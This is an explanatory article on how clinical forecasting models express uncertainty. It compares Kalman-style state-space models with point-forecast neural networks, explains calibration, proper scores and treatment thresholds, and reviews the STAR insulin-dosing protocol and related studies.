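# Uncertainty in clinical forecasting: Kalman-style state-space models and point-estimate neural networks

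## What does a clinical forecast predict, and how is its uncertainty checked?

A clinical forecast predicts a patient's future measurements from those already on record, such as blood glucose an hour from now or blood pressure over the next six hours. Much clinical forecasting uses one of two families of model. State-space models, whose best-known calculation is the Kalman filter, describe a hidden condition of the body that changes over time and produces noisy readings. Their calculations produce a *predictive distribution*, which is the set of probabilities a model gives to all possible values of a future measurement. Neural networks learn patterns from the records of thousands of patients. Unless designed to do more, many of them produce only a *point forecast*, which is a single predicted value with no statement of how far off it may be.

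One quantity that clinical forecasts predict is mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Intensive care units record it around the clock and treat patients to keep it within limits. Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit*, studied patients recovering from heart and chest surgery. The median pressure in their German data was 75 mmHg, half of all readings lay between 68 and 83, and the usual lower target is 65. Every five minutes, their models used all observations so far to forecast the pressure at five-minute intervals up to 120 minutes ahead. Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, worked in hourly steps, using 24 hourly values to forecast six vital signs over the next six hours. Their forecasts of mean arterial pressure were off by 7.67 mmHg on average.

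Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the patient's history up to time $t$ and $y_{t+h}$ the reading $h$ steps later. A probabilistic forecast estimates the whole distribution $p(y_{t+h} \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$, while a point forecast is one number, usually meant as the mean or median of that distribution. The target is a future *reading*, which differs from the true pressure by the instrument's error, so the predictive distribution has to be wide enough to include that error.

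### What makes patient data difficult

The reference instrument for blood pressure in intensive care is a catheter in an artery, connected by fluid-filled tubing to a sensor. *Noninvasive Techniques for Blood Pressure Measurement Are Not a Reliable Alternative*, a trial in 50 intensive-care patients, found that mean pressure measured with a cuff and stethoscope differed from the catheter reading by 2.1 mmHg on average. With an automatic cuff, the average difference was 5.4 mmHg in the opposite direction.

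The catheter can also distort the pressure it measures. *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter* describes two main kinds of distortion: underdamping, where the tubing resonates and exaggerates each pulse, and overdamping, where friction flattens it. Air bubbles, clots and kinks cause overdamping, according to *Applied physiology at the bedside*, which recommends that staff routinely check the line by briefly opening it to a 300 mmHg source and watching how the trace settles. This check also leaves an artefact in the record, which *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models* simulates as square waves lasting 5 to 20 seconds. Some distortions last much longer. *Reliability of radial arterial pressure monitoring after cardiac surgery* counted seven episodes of more than 20 minutes and three of more than an hour, and found that the raw signal overstated systolic pressure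 (the peak of each beat) by about 5 mmHg in the first hour.

Researchers usually clean such data with plausibility limits. Hinrichs and colleagues deleted any mean pressure below 8 or above 170 mmHg. Such limits catch a 300 mmHg reading caused by a flush but miss a systolic reading that is 5 mmHg too high.

Vital signs are also recorded unevenly. In the data of Nie and colleagues, temperature was present in about 23% of hourly bins and every other vital sign in more than 89%. Missingness also differs between hospitals. Blood pressure was missing about 21% of the time in the American records that Hinrichs and colleagues used for external testing, compared with roughly 2 to 3% for vital signs in their German data. The gaps are informative, because staff may measure an unstable patient more often. A common remedy is to carry the last value forward, but this makes an old reading look like a new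 one. Nie and colleagues therefore gave their model two extra inputs for each variable, a mask (1 if a reading exists in that hour, 0 if not) and the number of hours since the last reading. On their data, the extra inputs made almost no difference to point accuracy.

Treatment during the forecast period can change the value against which a forecast is scored. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is about to fall to 55 and a nurse raises the dose of a drug that tightens the blood vessels. The record then shows 72, and researchers score the forecast against that. A model therefore learns to predict blood pressure under the care that staff usually give. Hinrichs and colleagues suspected that their networks, which received no drug data, had learned to allow for such interventions. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) found little difference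 between models on mean arterial pressure and suggested that tight medical control was the reason. Breathing rate is an extreme case. A ventilator can hold it in the normal range while the patient is still very ill, as Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues point out in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026).

### Two families of model, two kinds of output

In the simplest *state-space model* of blood pressure, the hidden state is the true pressure. It changes between time steps by a random amount whose variance is the *process noise*, $Q$. Each reading equals the state plus an error whose variance is the *measurement noise*, $R$. The *Kalman filter* recursively calculates the mean and covariance of the hidden state when the model is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. After each reading, it corrects its estimate by a fraction of the *innovation*, the difference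 between the new measurement and the model's forecast of it. The state can also include many variables. When these come from a mechanistic model of the body, such as equations for glucose and insulin, correcting the model with incoming measurements is called *data assimilation*.

A neural network is a flexible function with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a chosen measure of error on past patients. A *point-estimate network* has one output for each forecast, but neural networks can be built to have more. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general forecasting literature. Two well-known networks, N-BEATS and PatchTST, give points, while DeepAR gives the parameters of a distribution at every step. Most of the newest large forecasting networks give quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below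 with stated probabilities.

The kind of model and the kind of output are therefore separate choices.

| | Point forecast | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **State-space model** | Exponential smoothing as Hinrichs and colleagues used it; a Kalman filter whose user keeps the mean and discards the variance | A Kalman filter reporting the mean and variance of the next reading |
| **Neural network** | The recurrent and Transformer networks of Hinrichs and colleagues | The networks of Nie and colleagues and of Ross and colleagues |

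Exponential smoothing averages past readings, giving older ones less weight. It belongs in the top row because it has a state-space formulation. Hinrichs and colleagues say that intervals for it are easy to obtain under strong assumptions, but they reported only point forecasts for all nine of their models, so their comparison of statistical methods with networks covers only accuracy.

Machine-learning papers call networks such as Mamba "structured state space models", a name easily confused with Kalman-style state-space models. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks as generic sequence encoders, and they belong in the bottom row.

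### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise and chance, and would remain even if the model were known exactly. *Epistemic uncertainty* concerns the model or its parameters, and more relevant data could reduce it. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, the variance of a forecast splits into the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \mathcal{H}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \mathcal{H}, \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \mathcal{H}, \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

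Suppose three networks are trained on different samples of patients, and each gives a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. For a familiar kind of patient, they forecast 73, 75 and 77 mmHg. The average variance within the networks is 100, the variance between their forecasts is 2.7, and the combined standard deviation is 10.1 mmHg. For a patient unlike any in the training data, they forecast 60, 75 and 90 mmHg. The variance between their forecasts is then 150, and the combined standard deviation rises to 15.8 mmHg. A single network with a learned variance would have given a standard deviation of 10 mmHg for both patients.

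The boundary between noise and predictable variation depends on the model's inputs. If drug doses are missing from the inputs, their effects look like chance. Including the doses makes part of that apparent noise predictable.

### What a point forecast aims at

Most networks learn by reducing either the squared error or the absolute error, and the choice decides which feature of the distribution they aim for. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $y$ given the history. For any forecast $a$,

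$$\mathbb{E}[(y-a)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(y) + (a-\mu)^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=\mu$, so squared-error training aims at the conditional mean. With absolute error, raising $a$ slightly increases the error whenever $y$ lies below $a$ and reduces it whenever $y$ lies above. The two effects balance when both are equally likely, that is, at the median.

The mean and the median can give different forecasts for the same patient. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of staying at 75 mmHg and a 20% chance of dropping to 50. The mean is 70, a value that will not occur. The median is 75, the same as for a patient with no risk of a drop.

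A score can also mislead when it doesn't suit the quantity being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the true process reported its mean each day, and a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97), but the statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61). Absolute error was the wrong score for the statistician's forecasts because they were means.

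### Coverage, calibration, sharpness and scores

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the future measurement with a stated probability, such as 90%. According to Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, almost all studies that forecast vital signs report point errors only, so a reader has no interval to check. Where intervals $[l_i, u_i]$ do exist, their *coverage* over $n$ outcomes is the share that fall inside:

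$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

Even if a model's 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated, their measured coverage on 100 independent outcomes will usually fall anywhere from 84% to 96%. Readings from one patient tend to be similar, so 100 of them provide less information about coverage than 100 independent outcomes.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events predicted with probability $p$ should occur with frequency $p$ (*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, 2022). *Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set the goal, adopted by most later work, of making the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

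Two scores combine both qualities in one number, and lower is better for each. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is held constant, only the squared error varies, so training on squared error amounts to assuming a Gaussian of the same width for every patient and every hour.

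The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the cumulative distribution $F$ of the forecast with a step at the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give two equivalent forms:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form shows that for a point forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error, so it keeps the unit mmHg.

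Both scores are *strictly proper*, which means that if outcomes follow a distribution $G$, the expected score is lowest when the forecast is $G$ and higher for any other forecast. Forecasters therefore cannot gain on average by reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the CRPS as stable to outliers, whereas the Gaussian NLL grows with the square of the forecast error.

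### One interval too narrow, one too wide

Suppose the next pressure reading follows a Gaussian with mean 75 and standard deviation 10 mmHg. Two forecasters both predict a mean of 75, but one gives a standard deviation of 5 mmHg and the other gives 20. A third forecaster gives the correct distribution, for comparison. The scores are long-run averages.

| | Too narrow | Correct | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
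| Standard deviation given (mmHg) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% interval (mmHg) | 66.8 to 83.2 | 58.6 to 91.4 | 42.1 to 107.9 |
| Actual coverage | 59% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Mean absolute error (mmHg) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| NLL | 4.53 | 3.72 | 4.04 |
| CRPS (mmHg) | 6.10 | 5.64 | 6.56 |
| Probability given to a reading below 65 | 2% | 16% | 31% |

The three forecasts have the same mean absolute error, but coverage shows that two of them are faulty. The last row shows how much the width matters to anyone watching the 65 mmHg target. Both proper scores rank the same forecast first, but the NLL ranks the narrow forecast last and the CRPS ranks the wide one last. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so this disagreement is not a defect in either score, and the choice of score has to suit the use.

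Good coverage alone is also a weak test. Nie and colleagues compared their network with a simpler version that treated each variable and hour as independent. The simpler version's coverage was closer to the stated 50%, 80% and 95%, but it did worse on both NLL and CRPS.

A forecast can have good average coverage even without a model. Half of the mean pressures in the German data lie between 68 and 83 mmHg, so using that range as the 50% interval for every patient at every hour would give almost perfect average coverage in those data. Yet the interval would contain no information specific to any patient. Gneiting and colleagues simulate this kind of "climatological" forecaster, which always issues the long-run distribution and passes the standard calibration check.

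### Correct on average, wrong for the sickest

Intervals can have the right coverage overall and still be dangerously unreliable for some patients. The simplest form of *conformal prediction*, a method that sets interval widths from a model's past errors on separate data, puts the same margin around every forecast. Suppose 90% of forecasts concern stable patients, with errors that have a standard deviation of 9 mmHg, and 10% concern unstable patients, with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. A margin of 16.5 mmHg either way covers 93% of outcomes for stable patients but only 59% for unstable patients, for whom staff would most want a reliable range. Overall coverage is still 90%, the intended level.

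Gneiting and colleagues analyse an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, one too low, and one gives too wide a spread. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel, so the stated and observed frequencies never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Gneiting and colleagues' stricter standard, "complete" calibration, requires agreement in every subsequence of forecasts, such as those for a particular group of patients. Researchers can't test every subgroup with a finite dataset, but they can test those that they have clinical reasons to worry about.

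Nie and colleagues report larger point errors in the 24 hours before a deterioration event and in records with many gaps, and warn that "global averages alone would hide these patterns." They broke down the errors by group but not the coverage, so we don't know whether the intervals contained the true values as often as they should have for those patients. Coverage could have held despite the larger errors if the intervals had widened to match.

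### When the forecast becomes a risk score

A *risk score* is the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as blood pressure falling below 65 mmHg at any time in the next six hours. It is calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. Good intervals for each hour do not guarantee this, because the risk also depends on how the hours are related. Suppose the chance of staying above 65 is 90% in each of the six hours. The chance of staying above it throughout would be 53% if the hours were independent, but 90% if the pressure always stayed above 65 in either all six hours or none. The hourly intervals could be the same in both cases. The risk also depends on the tail of the distribution beyond the threshold, which a check of the central 50% or 80% interval barely tests.

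Nie and colleagues' 95% intervals covered 95.8% of readings, but a score derived from the same forecasts, for a clinical event recorded in their dataset, was poorly calibrated. Its calibration slope was 0.338, where 1 is ideal, and stated and observed risk differed by 0.385 on average. The event followed only about 1% of the time windows, so the stated risks must have averaged at least 37%. Classifiers built for the event had a similar average gap between stated and observed risk, so the forecasting step is probably not the main cause.

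Ross and colleagues estimated the probability that five vital signs would all stay in the normal range for 12 hours, to help identify patients who might switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Their network ranked patients well, but its probabilities were consistently too low. They attribute this to the Gaussian likelihood, which is poorly suited to the outliers in hospital records. Plausibly, a few extreme readings in training inflate the fitted variance, which would put more of the simulated futures outside the normal range.

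## Why is a single predicted number not enough for a medical decision?

A forecast helps a patient only if it changes what staff do, and most treatments can do harm as well as good. Suppose a nurse cuts a patient's insulin. If blood glucose was about to fall dangerously low (*hypoglycaemia*), the cut prevents it. Otherwise, the patient spends a few hours with glucose too high. The decision depends on how likely hypoglycaemia is, and a single predicted glucose value doesn't include that probability.

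### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer gave the standard rule in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). They were writing about the probability that a patient has a disease, but the algebra is the same for a future event. Let $p$ be the probability of the event without treatment, $B$ the net benefit of treating a patient who would have had it, and $C$ the net harm of treating a patient who would not, in the same units. Treatment is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

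$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the benefit of preventing hypoglycaemia is 19 times the harm of a needless cut in insulin, the threshold for cutting insulin is a 1/20, or 5%, probability of hypoglycaemia. If the benefit is only three times the harm, the threshold is 25%.

A doctor with only a point forecast might act when the predicted value falls below the danger line. If the forecast is a median, the doctor is then acting when the probability of a value below the line exceeds 50%, which is the right threshold only when $B$ and $C$ are equal. For hypoglycaemia they are far from equal, so the doctor would act much too late.

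The probability has to refer to what would happen without the treatment. A model trained on patients under usual care can therefore understate the risk for the patients whom staff usually rescue.

Many decisions are about how much to treat, and there unequal costs make a quantile the right target. Suppose a doctor sets the dose as if glucose will be $a$, and it turns out to be $y$. Each unit by which $a$ was too high costs $c_o$, because the patient received too much insulin. Each unit by which it was too low costs $c_u$. Raising $a$ slightly adds $c_o$ whenever $y$ lies below $a$, which has probability $F(a)$, and saves $c_u$ the rest of the time. The two balance when

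$$c_o F(a) = c_u\,(1-F(a)), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(a) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

When $c_o = c_u$, this gives the median, the same answer as for absolute error. When $c_o = 19c_u$, it gives the 5th percentile, so the doctor should plan for a glucose value that the patient has only a 5% chance of falling below.

### Two patients with the same forecast

Two patients each have a predicted glucose of 6.0 mmol/L, well inside the range that intensive care units aim for. The model's standard deviation is 0.5 for the first patient and 1.5 for the second. In this example, both predictive distributions are normal, and staff want at most a 5% risk of a value below 4.0.

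| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean (mmol/L) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation (mmol/L) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Risk of falling below 4.0 | 0.003% | 9.1% |
| 5th percentile (mmol/L) | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Lowest mean that keeps the risk to 5% (mmol/L) | 4.8 | 6.5 |

The last row is calculated as $4.0 + 1.645\sigma$. The first patient could safely receive more insulin. The second is already over the limit and needs less insulin or more food, enough to raise the mean to about 6.5. That change would also increase the chance of exceeding 8.0 mmol/L from 9% to 15%.

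The calculated risk is accurate only if the standard deviation is. Suppose the model gives the second patient a standard deviation of 1.0 when the correct figure is 1.5. Staff would then accept a mean of 5.6, believing the risk to be 5% when it is actually about 14%. Low-glucose alarms built on Kalman filters depend on the filter's standard deviation in the same way.

### When a point forecast is enough

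There are decisions for which the mean is all that anyone needs. Suppose glucose will be $y = m - gu + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is the predicted value without extra insulin, $u$ is the extra dose, $g$ is the fall per unit of dose and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. If the loss is the squared distance from a target $r$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-r)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) + (m-gu-r)^2.$$

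The dose affects only the second term, so the best dose is $u = (m-r)/g$ however large the noise is. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. It extends to many steps when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, and the controller then needs only the mean from a Kalman filter. (The filter still uses its variances to calculate that mean.)

Certainty equivalence fails once the effect of the treatment is itself uncertain. If $g$ has mean $\bar g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$, a larger dose also brings a larger spread of outcomes, and the best dose becomes

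$$u = \frac{\bar g\,(m-r)}{\bar g^2+\sigma_g^2}.$$

Suppose a patient's glucose is heading for 10 mmol/L, the target is 6, and each extra unit of insulin per hour lowers glucose by 1 mmol/L on average. If that effect were certain, the best dose would be 4 extra units per hour. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best dose falls to 3.2, even though the loss treats high and low values alike. Penalising hypoglycaemia more heavily would lower the dose further.

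A point forecast is also enough if the spread is the same for every patient, because staff can add one fixed safety margin to all forecasts. If the whole plausible range lies on one side of the treatment threshold, its exact width doesn't matter. Staff can't safely assume either condition in intensive care, where patients' responses to insulin differ widely and can change within hours.

### STAR: choosing an insulin dose from a range

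Critically ill patients often develop high blood glucose because stress hormones and inflammation make their bodies resist insulin. STAR (Stochastic Targeted), a computerised protocol from Christchurch, New Zealand, uses forecast ranges of these patients' glucose to choose their insulin and feeding rates. Evans, Shaw and colleagues describe its original rules in *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (2011).

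The calculation starts with *insulin sensitivity*, $S_I$, a measure of how strongly insulin lowers a patient's glucose. Nobody can read it off a bedside monitor, so STAR infers it each hour from recent glucose readings and the known insulin and nutrition. A simplified version of the physiological model shows how:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -p_G\,G - S_I\,G\,I + D(t)$$

Here $G$ is blood glucose, $I$ is the insulin active in the tissues, $p_G G$ is the glucose that leaves the blood without insulin's help, and $D$ is the net glucose coming in from food and the liver. STAR treats $S_I$ as constant for an hour. Integrating over that hour, from glucose $G_0$ to $G_1$, leaves one unknown:

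$$S_I = \frac{G_0 - G_1 - p_G\int G\,dt + \int D\,dt}{\int G\,I\,dt}$$

If glucose fell further than food and insulin would normally explain, the calculated sensitivity goes up. Everything the model leaves out also ends up in this number, including the glucose meter's error.

The next step is to forecast how sensitivity may change over the next one to three hours. STAR looks at what happened to earlier patients. Its original forecast model took pairs of consecutive values, $S_n$ and $S_{n+1}$, and applied *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth bump on each observed pair and adds up the bumps. A slice through the resulting surface at the patient's current value gives the distribution of the next one:

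$$p(S_{n+1}\mid S_n) = \frac{p(S_n,\,S_{n+1})}{p(S_n)}$$

Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019), in *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, added the previous hour's value, so the forecast depends on both $S_n$ and $S_{n-1}$. Patients whose sensitivity has been steady tend to stay steady, so the newer model usually gives a narrower range when the last change was within 20% in either direction and a wider one when it was larger.

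STAR then runs the physiological model forward for each possible combination of insulin and feeding, using percentiles of future insulin sensitivity to get a range of glucose outcomes. Higher sensitivity means lower glucose, so the 95th percentile of sensitivity produces the 5th percentile of glucose, and vice versa.

The dosing rules use that range directly. In the 2011 version, nurses could choose to measure again after one, two or three hours when glucose was between 4.0 and 7.5 mmol/L and the forecast risk was acceptable. For a one-hour interval, STAR selected the treatment that put the 95th percentile at 6.5, unless that would push the 5th percentile below 4.0, in which case it put the 5th percentile at 4.0. For two or three hours, it put the 5th percentile at 4.4, which allowed a greater chance of glucose ending above 6.5. This is the quantile rule derived above, with doctors choosing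 the 5% limit by clinical judgement rather than by an explicit calculation of harms.

STAR searched a fixed set of treatments. Insulin ranged from 0 to 6 units per hour, mostly in half-unit steps, and could rise by at most 3 units per hour between measurements. Feeding ranged from 30% to 100% of the goal and could change by at most 20 percentage points. If several treatments qualified, STAR chose the one closest to the current treatment, to save work. When both insulin and feeding had to change, it chose the option with the most food. When glucose was above 7.5 mmol/L, it aimed for a forecast median of 85% of the current value. STAR also used the forecast to check the last dose. If a new reading was more than 1 mmol/L below the 5th percentile of the previous forecast, STAR stopped background insulin infusions and limited the next interval to one hour.

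STAR is a state-space model in the broad sense, with insulin sensitivity as the hidden state, but it isn't a standard Kalman filter. It takes its transition distribution from earlier patients' records, without assuming that changes are linear or Gaussian. It also fits sensitivity directly to the readings instead of weighing each innovation by $Q$ and $R$, then forecasts from the fitted value as if it were exact. The forecast's spread still includes some of the fitting error, because the earlier patients' values contained similar errors. Evans and colleagues also rely on the limits on dose changes to protect against errors in the glucose reading.

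Uyttendaele and colleagues tested both forecast models on 681 treatment episodes by cross-validation, in which each model forecasts for patients whose data were not used to build it. The one-hour ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, should have contained 90% of the next sensitivity values. On average, both models came close, with the older model's ranges containing 91.4% and the newer model's 90.5%. The newer model's ranges were narrower in 74% of hours, with a median reduction of 24%. These results are for the fitted sensitivity, and the percentage of next glucose readings that fall within their forecast ranges could differ. Other researchers have since tested a neural network against STAR's forecast model.

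### What STAR has achieved in patients

The 2011 pilot covered seven treatment episodes in six people, counting one man's two consecutive episodes as separate patients. Evans and colleagues compared the results with records from 371 patients treated under SPRINT, an earlier protocol at the same hospital. *Translating A Risk-Based Glycaemic Control Framework for Critically Ill Patients*, by Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, gave interim results from Liège, Belgium. Ten patients received the full protocol, 12 received a version that controlled only insulin, and the comparison group was 20 earlier patients under the unit's standard protocol. The largest study, *Tight glycemic control can be achieved in adult ICU patients safely* by Seret, Uyttendaele and colleagues (2026), had no control group and covered 1,430 episodes in 1,085 patients during routine use in Christchurch from April 2019 to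 December 2024.

| Study | Groups | Glucose in range | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | STAR; SPRINT records | 76%; 79% (4.0 to 7.0 mmol/L) | Below 4.0: 4.2%; 3.8% |
| Uyttendaele and colleagues, Liège | Full STAR; insulin only; earlier patients | 88%; 78%; 55% (4.4 to 8.0) | Below 4.0: 1%; 0.5%; 0.5% |
| Seret and colleagues | STAR only | 71% (4.4 to 8.0) | Below 4.0: 0.3% |

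No STAR patient in the first two studies had severe hypoglycaemia (blood glucose below 2.2 mmol/L). In the third, it occurred in three of the 1,430 episodes, and in two of those the patient was not receiving insulin. A further pilot, *Model-based glycemic control in a Malaysian intensive care unit* (2019), assessed 142 patients.

This is a good safety record for a protocol that aims at near-normal glucose, but it is much harder to tell how much of it comes from forecasting a range. Testing the uncertainty estimate would require a group that received doses based on STAR's median forecast alone, and these comparisons had no such group. STAR combined the range forecast with a physiological model, a computer that applied the rules consistently, limits on doses, control of feeding and frequent measurements.

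The Liège results show how much the other parts may matter. Both STAR groups used forecast ranges, but the full version kept glucose in the target band 88% of the time and the insulin-only version 78%. The investigators attribute the difference to feeding control, though with 10 and 12 patients it could also be partly chance. Staff measured glucose 12 times a day in the full STAR group and seven times a day in the earlier patients. The standard protocol aimed for a higher band, 5.6 to 8.3 mmol/L, but STAR did better even in that band (84% against 54%).

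Seret and colleagues claim more than their study design supports. They attribute the quality of glucose control directly to the newer forecast model, but they had no patients on the older model for comparison. They also contrast their rate of severe hypoglycaemia, 0.2% of episodes, with rates of 1 to 7% under other protocols, which treated different patients. Their analysis left out 27% of episodes, including any shorter than ten hours.

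If STAR always placed the 5th percentile at 4.4 mmol/L and its ranges were calibrated for glucose, about 5% of values would fall below 4.4, but only 0.9% of the reported values did. Dose limits and the hours spent bringing down high glucose probably explain part of the gap, but the ranges may also be wider than necessary. Low rates of hypoglycaemia are good for patients, but they don't prove that the stated probabilities are right.

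Simulation can better isolate the effect of the forecast. Uyttendaele and colleagues ran the 681 episodes as "virtual patients", keeping STAR's dosing approach and changing only the forecast model. The newer model's generally narrower ranges raised the median insulin rate from 2.5 to 3.0 units per hour and time between 4.4 and 6.5 mmol/L from 56% to 61%. Time in the wider band stayed at 88%, and severe hypoglycaemia affected 11 virtual patients under both models. Narrower ranges with similar coverage therefore gave somewhat tighter control with no visible loss of safety. The investigators had expected a bigger difference. They point out that the 95th percentile of sensitivity, which matters most for dosing, moved by only about 6%, often too little to change a dose set in half-unit steps. *STAR-3D Clinical Trial Results*, by Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, reports improved performance and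 safety with the newer model in patients too. Both studies compare one predictive distribution with another, so they don't show how either would perform against a good point forecast with a fixed margin.

A randomised trial would settle part of the question. ANZCTR's *Hyperglycaemia in Neonates Trial* (2014), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry, describes a trial of a related insulin-dosing model in 138 premature babies. In one group, the computer sets the insulin dose and the time of the next glucose test. In the second, doctors set the dose and the computer times the tests. In the third, doctors decide both. The trial includes the second group because frequent testing could change how much hypoglycaemia staff detect, whatever the dose. The investigators assumed that computer dosing would cut the share of babies with hypoglycaemia from 50% to 22%. The entry, last updated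 in August 2016, still lists the trial as recruiting and has no results, and none seem to have appeared since. The design can separate the effect of dosing from that of testing, but not the effect of the forecast range from that of the physiological model behind it.

Better glucose control may not lead to better outcomes for patients. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, found that tight control changed neither mortality nor how long patients needed intensive care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial randomised more than 9,000 patients to a target of 80 to 110 mg/dL (4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L) or 180 to 215 mg/dL (10.0 to 11.9 mmol/L), with a computer algorithm as a guide. The algorithm was not STAR, and the trial compared targets, so it did not test forecasting. But its results make time in range, STAR's main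 measure of success, weak evidence of benefit to patients. Seret and colleagues did not analyse mortality or complications.

### The most probable parameters can give the wrong forecast

Many chemotherapy drugs suppress the bone marrow, so the patient's neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, fall for a week or two after each dose. If they fall too far, infection can kill the patient, but if they hardly fall at all, the dose may be too weak to work on the tumour. Doctors can fit a mechanistic model of neutrophil production to the patient's blood counts and use it to forecast the lowest count.

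*Bayesian Data Assimilation to Support Informed Decision Making in Individualized Chemotherapy* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of forecasting a patient's response to chemotherapy in a simulation study. The usual method combines prior knowledge with the patient's data to find the most probable set of parameters, then runs the model once with those values. Full Bayesian data assimilation keeps many plausible parameter sets, weighted by how well they agree with the data, and runs the model for all of them. Maier and colleagues object that the usual method gives no probability of toxicity or of ineffective treatment, and that its forecast may not be the most probable outcome.

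An example with invented numbers illustrates the second objection. Suppose the lowest neutrophil count, in billions per litre, is $2.0\,e^{-\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. After a few blood tests, $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. The most probable value of $\theta$ is 1.2, which gives a forecast of 0.60. Doctors class a count below 0.5 as grade 4, the most severe, so this forecast is outside grade 4. But the exponential squeezes the low counts together and spreads out the high ones, so the probability density of the count peaks at 0.47, which is in grade 4. The chance of falling below 0.5 is 35%.

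A doctor who would reduce the next dose at a 20% risk should reduce it for this patient, but the forecast of 0.60 alone doesn't show that. Reporting a standard deviation with the forecast is of limited help because the distribution is lopsided. The method has to run the whole set of plausible parameters through the model.

Maier and colleagues also found that updating the distribution one measurement at a time was the most computationally efficient way to handle patients whose response changes between treatment cycles. This efficiency matters for devices that patients could use to monitor themselves often. The study shows that the probabilities contain information relevant to dosing, but it does not establish whether patients do better when their doctors use them.

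### Ranking patients for review

Sometimes the decision is which patients to see first. About a third of inpatients in an English hospital are on antibiotics, far more than an infection team can review each day. Some of them could safely switch from a drip to tablets, and Ross and colleagues designed their forecasts to rank these patients. The system draws many possible futures from the network's predictive distribution and scores each patient by the share that meet the criteria for switching (all five vital signs normal for 12 hours). A point forecast would give only a yes or no for each patient, or at best a distance from the nearest limit.

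On test days in a London hospital group, 40% of patients met the criteria, compared with 88% of the five patients the network ranked highest each day. In American intensive care data, the figures were 12% and 39%.

These results don't show that ranking needs the predictive distribution. Ross and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier, built from decision trees, to predict directly whether a patient would meet the criteria. It scored 90% in London and 38% in the American data, about the same as the network. They argue for forecasting because doctors can look at the predicted vital signs behind a score and can change the criteria without retraining the model. For a patient on a ventilator, for instance, they can leave out the breathing rate.

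Ranking patients also requires less accurate probabilities than applying a treatment threshold. The network tends to understate the probabilities, but the order of the patients stays the same if every score is too low in the same way. A rule such as "review everyone above 30%" would miss many patients who should be reviewed. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), shows how much a model's usefulness can differ between the two tasks. In the American data the network scored 0.106. This is only slightly better than the 0.107 from giving every patient the same 12.2%, the overall share who met the criteria, which would provide no ranking at all.

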